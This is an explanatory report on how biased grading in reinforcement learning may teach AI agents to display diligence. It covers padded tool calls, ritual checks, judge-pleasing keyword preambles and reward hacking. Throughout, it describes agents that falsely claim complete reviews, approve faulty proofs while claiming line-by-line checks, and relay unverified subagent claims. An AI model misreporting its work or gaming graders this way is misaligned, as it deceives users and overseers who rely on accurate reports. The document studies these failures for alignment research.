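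Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If people prefer B to A 60% of the time, the scores fit best when B's is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If 90% of the time they prefer a run that issues the refund to an otherwise similar one that doesn't, the refund is worth about 2.20 points, so it still adds far more to the reward model's score than the padding does.

Even so, a developer who always takes the run with the higher score will get B every time, although the human graders would have chosen A in 40% of comparisons. The bias doesn't have to be common. If one grader in five always picks the longer run and the others choose at random, the longer run still wins 60% of comparisons, and the reward model applies the minority's preference to every run it scores.

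The reward model may also extend the preference beyond the cases people judged. In this example, five extra lookups add 0.41 points. If the score kept rising at that rate, about 27 lookups would add as much as the refund. People would probably stop giving credit long before that, since more visible work added little in some studies. But if no training pair contained more than five extra lookups, the reward model couldn't learn from the pairs where the credit should stop.

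A reward model could learn to reward visible effort even if the human graders don't prefer it. If the better runs in the training pairs usually contain more checks, graders may choose those runs purely for their results, and the model may still learn to give higher scores to runs with more checks. Reward models trained on outcomes, like the one Xia and colleagues built, don't inherit human preferences, but they can learn the same shortcut.

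Some influences on human votes leave no trace in the text. A reward model trained on votes from the French site would be given two answers and a choice, but not the fact that one answer had appeared all at once. This would mostly add noise if the site replayed every model's answers equally often. But if it replayed some models' answers more often than others', the reward model could learn to penalize those models' style when voters had actually penalized the instant display.

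## Why biased grades could teach agents to display diligence

A preference for B over A could do more harm in training than on a leaderboard. The argument that biased grades would teach agents to display diligence has four premises:

1. The score rises with displayed work when the result stays the same.
2. The display is cheaper to produce than a better result.
3. Training samples some runs that contain the display.
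4. No cost offsets the gain in score.

If all four hold, training will make the display more common.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a successful refund and 0.05 for every tool call. A issues the refund in 3 calls and scores 1.15, B issues it in 8 calls and scores 1.40, and C makes 8 calls without issuing it and scores 0.40. The grader correctly identifies whether the customer got the money, and C would need 15 more calls to match A. But B beats A by 0.25 because it made five more calls, and C beats an agent that makes one lookup and admits it can't issue the refund, which scores 0.05.

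How much a gap of 0.25 matters depends on the training method. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each run with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. These are the advantages for two groups of four runs:

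| Group | Grader | Each A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three As and one B | Outcome check | 0 | 0 | |
| Three As and one B | Success plus 0.05 per call | −0.58 | +1.73 | |
| Two As, one B, one C | Outcome check | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Two As, one B, one C | Success plus 0.05 per call | +0.33 | +1.00 | −1.67 |

In the first group every run succeeds, so an outcome check gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing. The grader that rewards calls gives scores with an average of 1.2125 and a standard deviation of 0.108. Dividing by this small standard deviation turns the 0.25 gap into a strong push towards B. In the second group, most of the push is against C, although B still gets three times as much credit as A.

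Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the bias's size. If the grader added only 0.001 per call, B would lead A by 0.005, but the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. When the runs in a group all have the same result, a bias too small to change a leaderboard can therefore affect training as much as a large one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect, in which advantages are larger when nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is low.

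Groups with a single result are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that all G attempts at a task succeed or all fail, for an agent with success rate p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With four attempts, this is 66% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and 96% for one that succeeds 99% of the time. For a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put it at 44% with eight attempts each. An outcome check provides no signal in these groups. The invented grader does, but its signal reflects only the number of calls, and it comes from a growing share of groups as the agent becomes more reliable.

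Two variants of the method treat the first group differently. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so B's advantage is only 0.19 and each A's is −0.06, and a small bias has a small effect. DAPO discards groups whose scores don't vary. It would discard this group of three As and one B if the developer applied that test only to success, but would keep it if the developer applied the test to the total score.

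A and B begin with the same three calls. If the wording is identical and every step has equal weight, B's positive advantage and the three negative ones cancel out on those shared steps. (*DeepSeekMath* averages over the length of each run, so there the cancellation is only approximate.) Training therefore mainly changes what the agent does after issuing the refund. The agent becomes more likely to look up the order again and less likely to reply to the customer straight away.

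### Premise 1: the score rises with displayed work

The premise that graders reward padding is the easiest to doubt. The evidence for it in agent runs is indirect for both model and human graders, and some judges were better at catching long failures than short ones. If a grader gives padded runs lower grades, training on those grades will make runs shorter.

A grader can teach agents to display diligence even if it rewards only some kinds of display. If a judge penalises five identical lookups but rewards one labelled "verification", training would teach the agent to add the label, because runs with the label would score higher than the others in their group. The preference must be consistent, though, because one that varied randomly between runs would mostly average out.

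Sometimes developers pay for tool calls on purpose. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, trained agents with a method called self-imitation, in which the agent also learns from its own earlier high-scoring runs. Their reward includes an outcome score of +1 for success or −1 for failure, and a bonus for using tools:

tool-call bonus = min(1, 0.1 × number of turns with a valid tool call)

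The bonus was meant to stop the agent giving up on tools. Without it, a model learning to solve maths problems by writing code made basic mistakes, such as forgetting to import a module or print a result. The errors lowered its reward, and it soon went back to reasoning in text alone.

Qin and colleagues multiply the bonus by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over the first 200 training steps, following half a cosine wave. Counting each call in the refund runs as one turn, and leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the scores would be:

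| Training step | Weight of the bonus | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.80 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.40 | −0.60 |
| 200 onwards | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Halfway through, A and B have exactly the scores the invented grader gave them. Because the bonus is capped at 1 point and success is worth 2 points more than failure, failures score below successes at every stage, but a padded success can still outscore a short one.

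The bonus for making calls sometimes improved performance. On problems from a 2025 maths competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with self-imitation scored 56.9% without the bonus and 60.1% with it. But on simulated household tasks, one smaller model's score fell from 90.6% to 85.2% when Qin and colleagues added the bonus. By the definition used here, a reward for needless calls has an effort bias whatever the developer's reason for it, but a temporary bias may be worth accepting if it gets the agent to learn a useful skill.

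### Premise 2: the display is cheaper than a better result

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers a general reason why biased grades could teach agents to display diligence. It proposes that any grader compresses a complicated goal into a simple score, so very different behaviour can earn the same mark. For example, a sound proof and a fabricated one might score equally well. Training then shifts towards surface features such as length, because these are easier to produce than better reasoning. The survey presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it.

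A good objection to the premise is that, for agents, a useful check often takes no more work than a useless one. Comparing the payment with the order takes one call, and so does looking up the order a second time. If the useful check also rescued 2 runs in every 100, it would add an average of 0.07 points under the invented grader, compared with 0.05 for the useless one, so training should favour the useful check.

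Given enough runs, the agent would probably learn which call to make. But it earns the 0.05 every time it makes a call, whereas the other 0.02 comes entirely from the few runs with a mistake to catch. In a group where the agent makes no mistakes, the two checks earn the same score. The agent would therefore learn to make an extra call well before it learned which one to make.

The objection is also weaker for tasks the agent has already mastered. An agent that issues the correct refund every time cannot improve the result, so it can raise its score only by displaying more work.

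### Premise 3: training samples the display

Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs. If an agent always replies to the customer as soon as it has issued the refund, it produces no padded runs for the grader to favour.

In practice, training samples so many runs that rare behaviour turns up. In their maths experiments, Qin and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 128 problems per step, or 2,048 runs. A habit that appears in one run in a thousand would appear about twice per step. Each appearance would also have a large effect, because a single B in a group with 15 As has an advantage of +3.87, more than twice its advantage in a group of four.

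This reply works best for simple displays, such as one more lookup or the words "I double-checked". An agent is unlikely to produce by chance an elaborate ritual check with a plausible test that could never fail, but it could get there gradually if each small addition raised the score. Padding is easy to learn this way under the invented grader, because each extra call adds 0.05 to the score and the agent can move from A to B one lookup at a time.

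### Premise 4: no cost offsets the gain

Padding uses up time and space, so an agent that pads too much will start to fail. When Qin and colleagues kept the tool-call bonus at full strength throughout training, the agent took more and more turns until it ran out of room to submit a final answer, and its accuracy dropped.

The risk that an extra call will cause a failure limits padding but doesn't prevent it. Under the invented grader, a call adds 0.05 points and a lost success subtracts 1 point, so an extra call raises the average score only if it increases the chance of failure by less than 5 percentage points. The threshold is the same for Qin and colleagues' reward at full weight, where a call adds 0.1 points and a lost success subtracts 2. An agent that added a call to every run could lose four successes per 100 runs and still get a higher average score.

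B's repeated lookups also make the customer wait, and somebody has to pay for the computation, but neither affects the grade unless the developer includes it. An overclaim adds almost no delay or expense.

Developers can penalise each call, or withhold credit for the process when a run fails, though both remedies have drawbacks. Qin and colleagues instead phased out the bonus. After training, their 32-billion-parameter model averaged about seven tool-call turns per maths problem when it had plenty of room, fewer than the ten that earned the maximum bonus. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how many of the seven were needed. Removing a bonus also stops encouraging padding but doesn't discourage it. Once A and B both score 1, the reward doesn't favour A, so a habit the agent picked up earlier may remain unless it causes failures.

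### When the grader can't see the result

The invented grader always knows whether the refund went through. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead models a human grader who sees only part of what happened in a run, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the rest. The run's apparent value is what the grader expects it to be worth given that belief, and its true value is what the grader would give it with full knowledge.

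If the apparent value is higher than the true value, the difference is the overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaged over all of an agent's runs:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training on the person's choices raises the apparent value. Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, each relative to an agent that is best by true value:

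- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained agent has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the trained agent has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

The theorem says that at least one of these must occur if three conditions hold. First, what happened in the run completely determines what the person sees. Second, training finds an agent that has the highest possible apparent value but is not one of the best by true value. Third, the agent it is compared with is one of the best by true value but does not have the highest apparent value.

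The equation shows why. The trained agent has a higher apparent value than the other agent but a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. This means it has more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

One of their examples produces both failures. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −1. By default, the log records only errors, so silence could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never tried. The agent can also choose a verbose log that confirms success, but the person dislikes reading it. Lang and colleagues leave some of the numbers open. If the installation works half the time and a verbose success is worth 1 point less, the average values are:

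| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value, sceptical person | Apparent value, trusting person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The sceptical person puts the chance that silence means success at 10%, and the trusting person puts it at 90%. Training on the sceptic's choices produces the verbose log, which is overjustification because the agent gives up half a point of true value to prove that it did the work. Training on the trusting person's choices produces deceptive inflation, where the agent does nothing and gets the credit. The default log is the best choice, but no level of trust leads to it being chosen, because skipping the installation gives the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

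Lang and colleagues trained simple simulated agents on this example, and the agents switched between the two failures almost exactly where the theory predicted. These simulations involved no language models or real people.

The sceptic in this example has no effort bias. A verbose log is evidence that the installation worked, so a higher score is fair. Even a grader that weighs evidence correctly can therefore lead an agent to give up more for proof than the proof is worth. B's repeated lookups prove nothing, but they would still count as overjustification if the grader wrongly took them as a sign that the refund had gone through, and if they had some downside, such as wasting the customer's time. The theorem allows for such mistaken beliefs. If the lookups have no downside, B is as good as A by true value and the theorem doesn't apply.

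Run C resembles skipping the installation, but the model covers only part of what makes C misleading. In the model, what the person sees depends on the state of the environment, so it cannot represent an agent that simply announces "verified and processed". Lang and colleagues mention false announcements as a further problem but leave them out. The theorem also describes the result of perfect training with unlimited comparisons, so it gives the direction in which a real agent's behavior would change but not the size of the change.

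They add that the two values would be equal on average if the person reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved. This would be hard to achieve during training because the agent's behaviour keeps changing.

### The rival explanation: goal misgeneralisation

An agent that reports a refund it never issued may have learned to do so from biased grades, but accurate grades could also have taught it this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes how an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In a new situation, the agent can still do what its developers intended, but it pursues a different goal that also fitted its training.

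*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a video game agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent could still get through the level skilfully but didn't reliably collect the coin.

Something similar could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the refund tool always worked in training and an outcome check graded every run. Each successful run would then include a payment and a message announcing it. The agent might have learned to pay the customer and report the payment truthfully, or only to reach the point where it sends the message. Both agents would behave the same way until the tool returned an error. The second would then still tell the customer that the refund had been paid, even though no grader had ever rewarded a false message.

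Adding tool errors to the training tasks wouldn't necessarily solve this. A simple outcome check gives 0 to both C and an agent that admits it couldn't issue the refund, so it doesn't favor honesty. The developer would also have to reward the honest report.

Padding could have a similar origin. If a second lookup often caught mistakes in the training tasks, the grader would have been right to reward it there, but the agent might carry the habit over to tasks where a second lookup can't catch anything.

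Incompetence could also explain run C. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent simply performs badly in a new situation. An agent that misreads an error message as a confirmation could produce run C without having learned the wrong goal.

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. For false reports, the distinction between the two matters because the remedies differ. If biased grades are the cause, the developer needs a better grader. If the agent has misgeneralised, a better grader won't help unless the training tasks also include cases where the agent does the work without reporting it, or reports it without doing it.

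The explanations also predict different behaviour. If biased grades are responsible, displays of diligence should become more common during training, even on familiar tasks, and take whatever form the grader rewards. If the agent has misgeneralised, its reports should be accurate on tasks like those in training and inaccurate on other tasks.

A developer could test this by training two copies of an agent on the same refund tasks, grading one with an outcome check and the other with the same check plus a bonus of 0.05 per tool call. If only the second copy learned to pad its runs, the bonus would be the likely cause. The developer could then make the refund tool fail. If both copies still said they had issued a refund, the bonus could not be the only cause of the false claim.

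## What trained agents have been seen to do

One published comparison, on padding, comes close to the experiment just described. Researchers varied whether needless tool calls earned credit, then counted the calls. For most other displays of effort, researchers have either counted the behaviour without testing its cause or described it without counting it.

### Extra and missing tool calls

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained small models to answer factual questions with a search engine. A run earned 1 point for a correct answer and a little extra for each good search. To identify good searches, they used a reward model trained on labels from the language model DeepSeek-R1, which had marked every search in a set of runs as necessary or unnecessary, and as well or badly phrased. A search earned credit only if it was judged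 both necessary and well phrased. With one of the two training algorithms, full credit was worth 0.05 points, coincidentally the same amount the invented grader gave for a tool call.

They also trained agents on each label alone. Suppose an agent makes two necessary searches and two well-phrased but needless ones. It earns 0.10 for searching if both labels count, and 0.20 if only the phrasing counts. A reward based on phrasing alone therefore has an effort bias by construction. These are the average numbers of searches the agents made after training, calculated from the results on seven sets of questions:

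| What earned credit | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Good phrasing alone | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Necessity alone | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Both | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The agent rewarded only for phrasing made about four searches regardless of the question. The setup allowed five rounds, so if the final answer used one, this agent was searching as often as it could. The other two agents searched more when the question had more steps, as one would hope.

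This is good evidence that a change in grading can cause padding. It supports the later steps of the argument, that once a grader rewards needless calls, an agent learns in training to make them despite their drawbacks. It doesn't show that an ordinary LLM judge rewards them, because the researchers removed the test of necessity themselves. Some of the extra searches may also have been useful. The agent rewarded for phrasing answered slightly more single-fact questions correctly than the agent rewarded for necessity (44.7% against 42.9%), though fewer multi-step ones (20.9% against 24.3%).

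Agents that get no reward for searching also run needless searches. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained only on correct answers had to say whether two airports, one in Pennsylvania and one in Puerto Rico, were in the same country. It found both locations, ran two nearly identical searches on whether Puerto Rico and the United States are the same country, and answered "Tasman Sea". In another, the agent had to name the writer of a country song. Its first search gave the right name, Kostas, but it searched again to confirm this, found a different man called Kostas, and answered with the name of the singer who had recorded the song. A grader who saw only that second search might well have credited the agent with care. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the value of their method, so they don't show how common such runs are.

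Training can also teach an agent to search less. Later searches in a run tend to score lower, because an early mistake hurts the searches that follow. Suppose first searches score 0.9 on average, second searches 0.7 and third searches 0.5. If training compares every search with the overall average of 0.7, an ordinary third search counts as below average, and the agent learns to stop before making one. If training compares third searches only with other third searches, an ordinary one counts as average. A 3-billion-parameter model made 2.36 searches per question when trained the first way and 2.72 when trained the second way.

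Ma, Yang and colleagues call the lower figure reward hacking, because the agent avoids low marks by searching less. That may be right, but a count of searches can't show whether the skipped searches would have helped. The result makes it hard to predict from the grader alone whether training will lengthen or shorten runs, since the same scores can do either depending on how the training algorithm compares them.

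### Checks that could not change anything

Ritual checks are harder to count than repeated searches, and the evidence on them is thinner.

The most exact description comes from *Lean4AgenticRL*, a method for training agents on software and command-line tasks. It divides each run into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug and repairing it, and rewards the agent for completing each. Code checks some of a stage's conditions, and an LLM judge checks those that need interpretation. One condition might be that the agent repeatedly tried to fix a fault and retest. *Lean4AgenticRL* warns that an agent "may learn" to satisfy this condition by running the same test command several times, which could mislead the judge.

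The reward formula shows what the trick would be worth. Every step in a stage gets the following reward:

| | Stage judged complete | Stage judged incomplete | Step matches a banned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Run fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

An agent that fooled the judge about a stage would therefore gain 1 point per step in a successful run and 0.4 in a failed one. The stage rewards apply only to groups in which every run fails or at least three quarters succeed. In a group where every run succeeds, the stage rewards and penalties would determine which runs training reinforces.

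The last column shows the defence, which uses simple programs to look for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A match turns any positive reward into a penalty. The programs can only subtract points, so an agent can't earn any from them. However, they work on the form of a command, so they might miss a ritual check that is worded differently each time.

*Lean4AgenticRL* describes the repeated test as something an agent may learn, but it also says that the penalties target commonly observed ways of hacking the stage reward. This suggests that the developers had seen at least some of the patterns on their list, though not necessarily the repeated test, so this case counts as anticipated rather than observed.

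In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related habit, which they call tool-call hacking, in agents that research questions online. The agent formats its calls correctly and may well get the answer right, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the calls return. To test for this, one can change what a tool returns and see whether the agent acts differently. In their illustration, they replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". A trained agent called DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it wanted. An agent trained with their method noted that the search had returned nothing relevant and said it would try another tool.

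That search was only a formality for DeepResearcher, since even a blank result didn't change its next step. *Proof-of-Use* describes the contrast as consistent across questions but shows a single example and gives no rate. It does measure which tools the agents chose. A version of DeepResearcher retrained with a wider set of tools made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. Heavy use of one tool isn't necessarily for show, and search results come with short extracts that are often enough, so these figures are weaker evidence than they may seem. But the retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets, so it probably made poor use of its extra tools.

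The paper attributes empty tool calls to training signals that reward calling tools rather than using them. But the reward it describes for these agents has only two parts, one for correct format and one for a correct answer. Neither rises with the number of calls, and no grader read the run and rewarded the searching. If DeepResearcher's calls were empty, it was probably because a correct answer gives credit to every earlier step, whether or not that step was used.

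Ma, Huang and colleagues built their test into their agent's training. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful. The researchers then replace the results it cited with irrelevant text and measure how far its confidence in "helpful" falls. A fall from 90% to 30% earns the agent 0.6 points. An agent that would say "helpful" regardless of the results earns nothing for saying it, because its confidence doesn't change.

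### A judge's favourite words

Displays can also be purely verbal. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems that improve their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In these systems one language model, the optimiser, rewrites the agent's instructions, and the system keeps the new version if its score holds up. For some tasks an LLM judge compared the agent's explanation of a faulty clause with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser told the agent to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them.

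The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses, though the paper doesn't give the precision figures.

The contract-compliance sets that used this judge had fewer than 20 cases each. If both percentages come from one such set, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. The two rates would then cover different numbers of cases, which makes the size of the rise uncertain. A rise is still likely, because rerunning an unchanged set usually changed the result by one case at most.

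Wahi calls the gain "lexical camouflage". That may be too harsh, because the paper also describes this type of judge failing correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase. In one case the agent and the human reviewer both flagged the same clause as invalid, but the judge failed the agent for explaining it from a different angle. Some explanations that passed after the change may therefore have been correct already, and the preamble only helped the judge recognise them.

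The case is fairly strong evidence about cause, because the optimiser was set up to raise the judge's score and found wording that did so, while the agent's ability to find faults stayed the same. Two things limit what it shows about trained agents. First, the optimiser changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, so it was selecting among instructions rather than doing reinforcement learning. Second, the agent displayed legal vocabulary rather than diligence. An optimiser that can find out that a judge favours legal terms could presumably also find out that it favours the word "verified", if it does. Another of Wahi's judges may have had a similar weakness. It gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive.

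### Overclaims

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current commercial agents falsely report work. It introduces a benchmark, OverclaimBench, that asks agents to review large sets of files. Most earlier tests broke the agent's tools or removed files it needed, then checked whether it admitted the problem. In OverclaimBench, the agent can do everything the user asks, and the only difficulty is the length of the work.

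The five tasks are to plan a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents, vet 240 mathematical proofs, check the security of a billing service, review a company's computing infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The last three involve 100 to 221 files each. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that the files for each task fit in the commercial models' context windows. The prompts don't encourage cheating, and they ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

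A program decides whether an agent read a file by searching the output of the agent's tools for lines that occur only in that file. One such line is enough, so an agent gets full marks for coverage if its search results include one from every file. An LLM judge then compares the agent's report with the list of unread files and classifies each incomplete review by whether the agent admitted the gap, said nothing about it, or explicitly claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading.

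They tested twelve models, with 20 runs per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. In 67.9% of them the agent failed to touch every file, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. The models misled in different ways:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Said nothing | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
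| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok made few false claims but left out a great deal. Opus 5 either admitted gaps in its reviews or falsely claimed to have read everything. Counting only false statements would make Grok look like the most honest of the twelve models, even though three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

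The reading measure does not penalize skimming, although in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines. An agent that says it read all 519 documents counts as overclaiming whether it missed one or opened only ten. The average gap was much larger than one document. In a follow-up where six of the models had to work alone, the average incomplete review left out about 23% of the files, going by the published averages. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

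An agent might skip files because it has correctly judged them irrelevant. To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, and recorded which lines revealed them. When an agent had read all the relevant lines, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. Otherwise it did so only 1.8% of the time. Grouped by the agent's report, the defects missed were:

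| What the agent did | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left a gap and said nothing | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left a gap and claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left a gap and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that overclaimed their coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents with complete coverage. They missed defects because they left lines unread, and their false claims hid this from users. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was unfinished.

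Some agents also misdescribed files they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the model approved it in some runs. In those reports, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then said that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. The faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and wrote out the version it expected. They give no rate for this behaviour, but it is the study's closest example of an agent trying to appear to have checked the work, as opposed to appearing to have covered all of it.

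**Delegation.** Many agents can hand parts of a job to copies of themselves, known as subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran six models with subagents either forbidden or required, for 600 runs each way:

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
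| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Smyth and colleagues stress the third row and conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The fourth row, calculated from their counts, is more favourable to subagents. A user who required them would have received a misleading report about a third less often, because more of the reviews were complete. The third row also compares different sets of runs. With subagents, only the gaps that were hardest to close remained, and the average incomplete review left out about 8% of the files instead of 23%. An agent may be less likely to notice or mention such a small gap.

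Delegation also makes it harder to decide what counts as an overclaim. The benchmark treats whatever the subagents read as read by the main agent, but the main agent may have only their reports. If a subagent says it has finished its share when it hasn't, the main agent can unknowingly repeat the false claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, where the company acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

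Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them large and scattered because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 80.4% figure therefore describes long, tedious reviews, and an agent asked to read five files would probably do far better. More capable models were not more honest about unfinished reviews in either of the two families tested. Evidence from ordinary use is less precise. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues (2026) of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes where the agent went against the developer's wishes, not 22.58% of all sessions.

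### Whether grading causes the overclaims

Smyth and colleagues say that OverclaimBench was not designed to find the cause. They tested finished products, and none of those models has a counterpart trained with a different grader for comparison. They suggest that graders may have rated a report admitting partial coverage below one claiming a full review, in which case training would have penalised honesty. They also consider goal misgeneralisation, since training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported.

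The agent may simply have lost track of what it had read. It may have listed 240 files, opened them in batches and not noticed that one batch was cut short. OverclaimBench counts any report contradicted by the record as an overclaim, even if the mistake was honest. But honest mistakes should go both ways, so a careless agent would sometimes say it had skipped files it had read. The benchmark groups all runs with full coverage together, whatever the agent said, so its figures can't show whether the errors mostly flatter the agent, though someone with the transcripts could easily check.

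In an earlier case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) attributes this to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained and graded o3, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is a diagnosis made after the fact, not a comparison between two ways of grading.

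OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting it couldn't do them. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The training may still have helped, but there are no OverclaimBench results for o3 to compare with. A model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible hasn't necessarily learned to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one. If OpenAI's diagnosis was right, the remedy seems to have been too narrow for this kind of task.

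Both companies now look for the behaviour in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that the GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, and that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". These entries show that developers treat overclaiming as a current problem, but they don't by themselves show what causes it.

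In a 2026 report that Smyth and colleagues cite, the evaluation organisation METR found more cheating on its hardest agent tasks. This fits the argument from biased grades, since a false claim takes little effort however hard the task is. But an agent that is merely overstretched would also make more mistakes on hard tasks, including mistakes about what it had done, so the pattern doesn't settle whether biased grades are the cause.

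### Performing for the grader

Training on biased grades could lead to displays of effort in two ways. An agent might pick up the habit of writing "verified" because runs with that word scored well, without representing the grader at all. Or it might learn more generally to work out what the grader would reward and supply it. The second kind of agent could produce displays that no grader had ever rewarded, and could change them as soon as it believed the grader had changed.

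Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this second tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo Research explains that an agent pursuing the grader's approval and an agent pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore train the model further on synthetic documents about what the grader rewards, so that it believes the grader rewards something that conflicts with the intended behaviour.

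Applied to the refund desk, the method might work as follows. One copy of the agent reads many invented documents from which it would conclude that the grader rewards reports of a completed refund. Another copy reads documents from which it would conclude that the grader rewards an honest admission of failure. Neither set tells the agent how to behave. The refund tool then fails, and the researcher counts how often each copy reports a refund anyway:

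effect of the belief = false reports when the agent thinks completion pays − false reports when it thinks honesty pays

If the copies make false reports in 40% and 10% of runs, the effect is 30 percentage points. An agent that announced refunds out of fixed habit would score zero, however often it did so, because its reports wouldn't depend on what it believed about the grader. To see whether training creates the tendency, the researcher would repeat the measurement on versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

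According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, the results suggest that a model's beliefs about its grader can come to influence its behaviour more as reinforcement learning goes on, and that some models then put finishing the task ahead of honesty. Højmark and colleagues tested this conflict in separate experiments.

This finding implies that such an agent could pad its runs even if its grader had no bias toward visible effort. The agent would only need to believe that graders reward visible work, which it could learn from text about LLM judges and their weaknesses. Correcting the grader would then help only if the agent found out about the correction. However, the experiments manipulate beliefs deliberately and strongly. They show that a model's behaviour can follow such a belief, but not what ordinary models believe about their graders or whether they expect visible effort to be rewarded.

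The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a broader version of the idea in his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Smyth and colleagues describe him as arguing that frontier agents oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success" to the detriment of real success and honesty. They present OverclaimBench as a way to quantify this claim.

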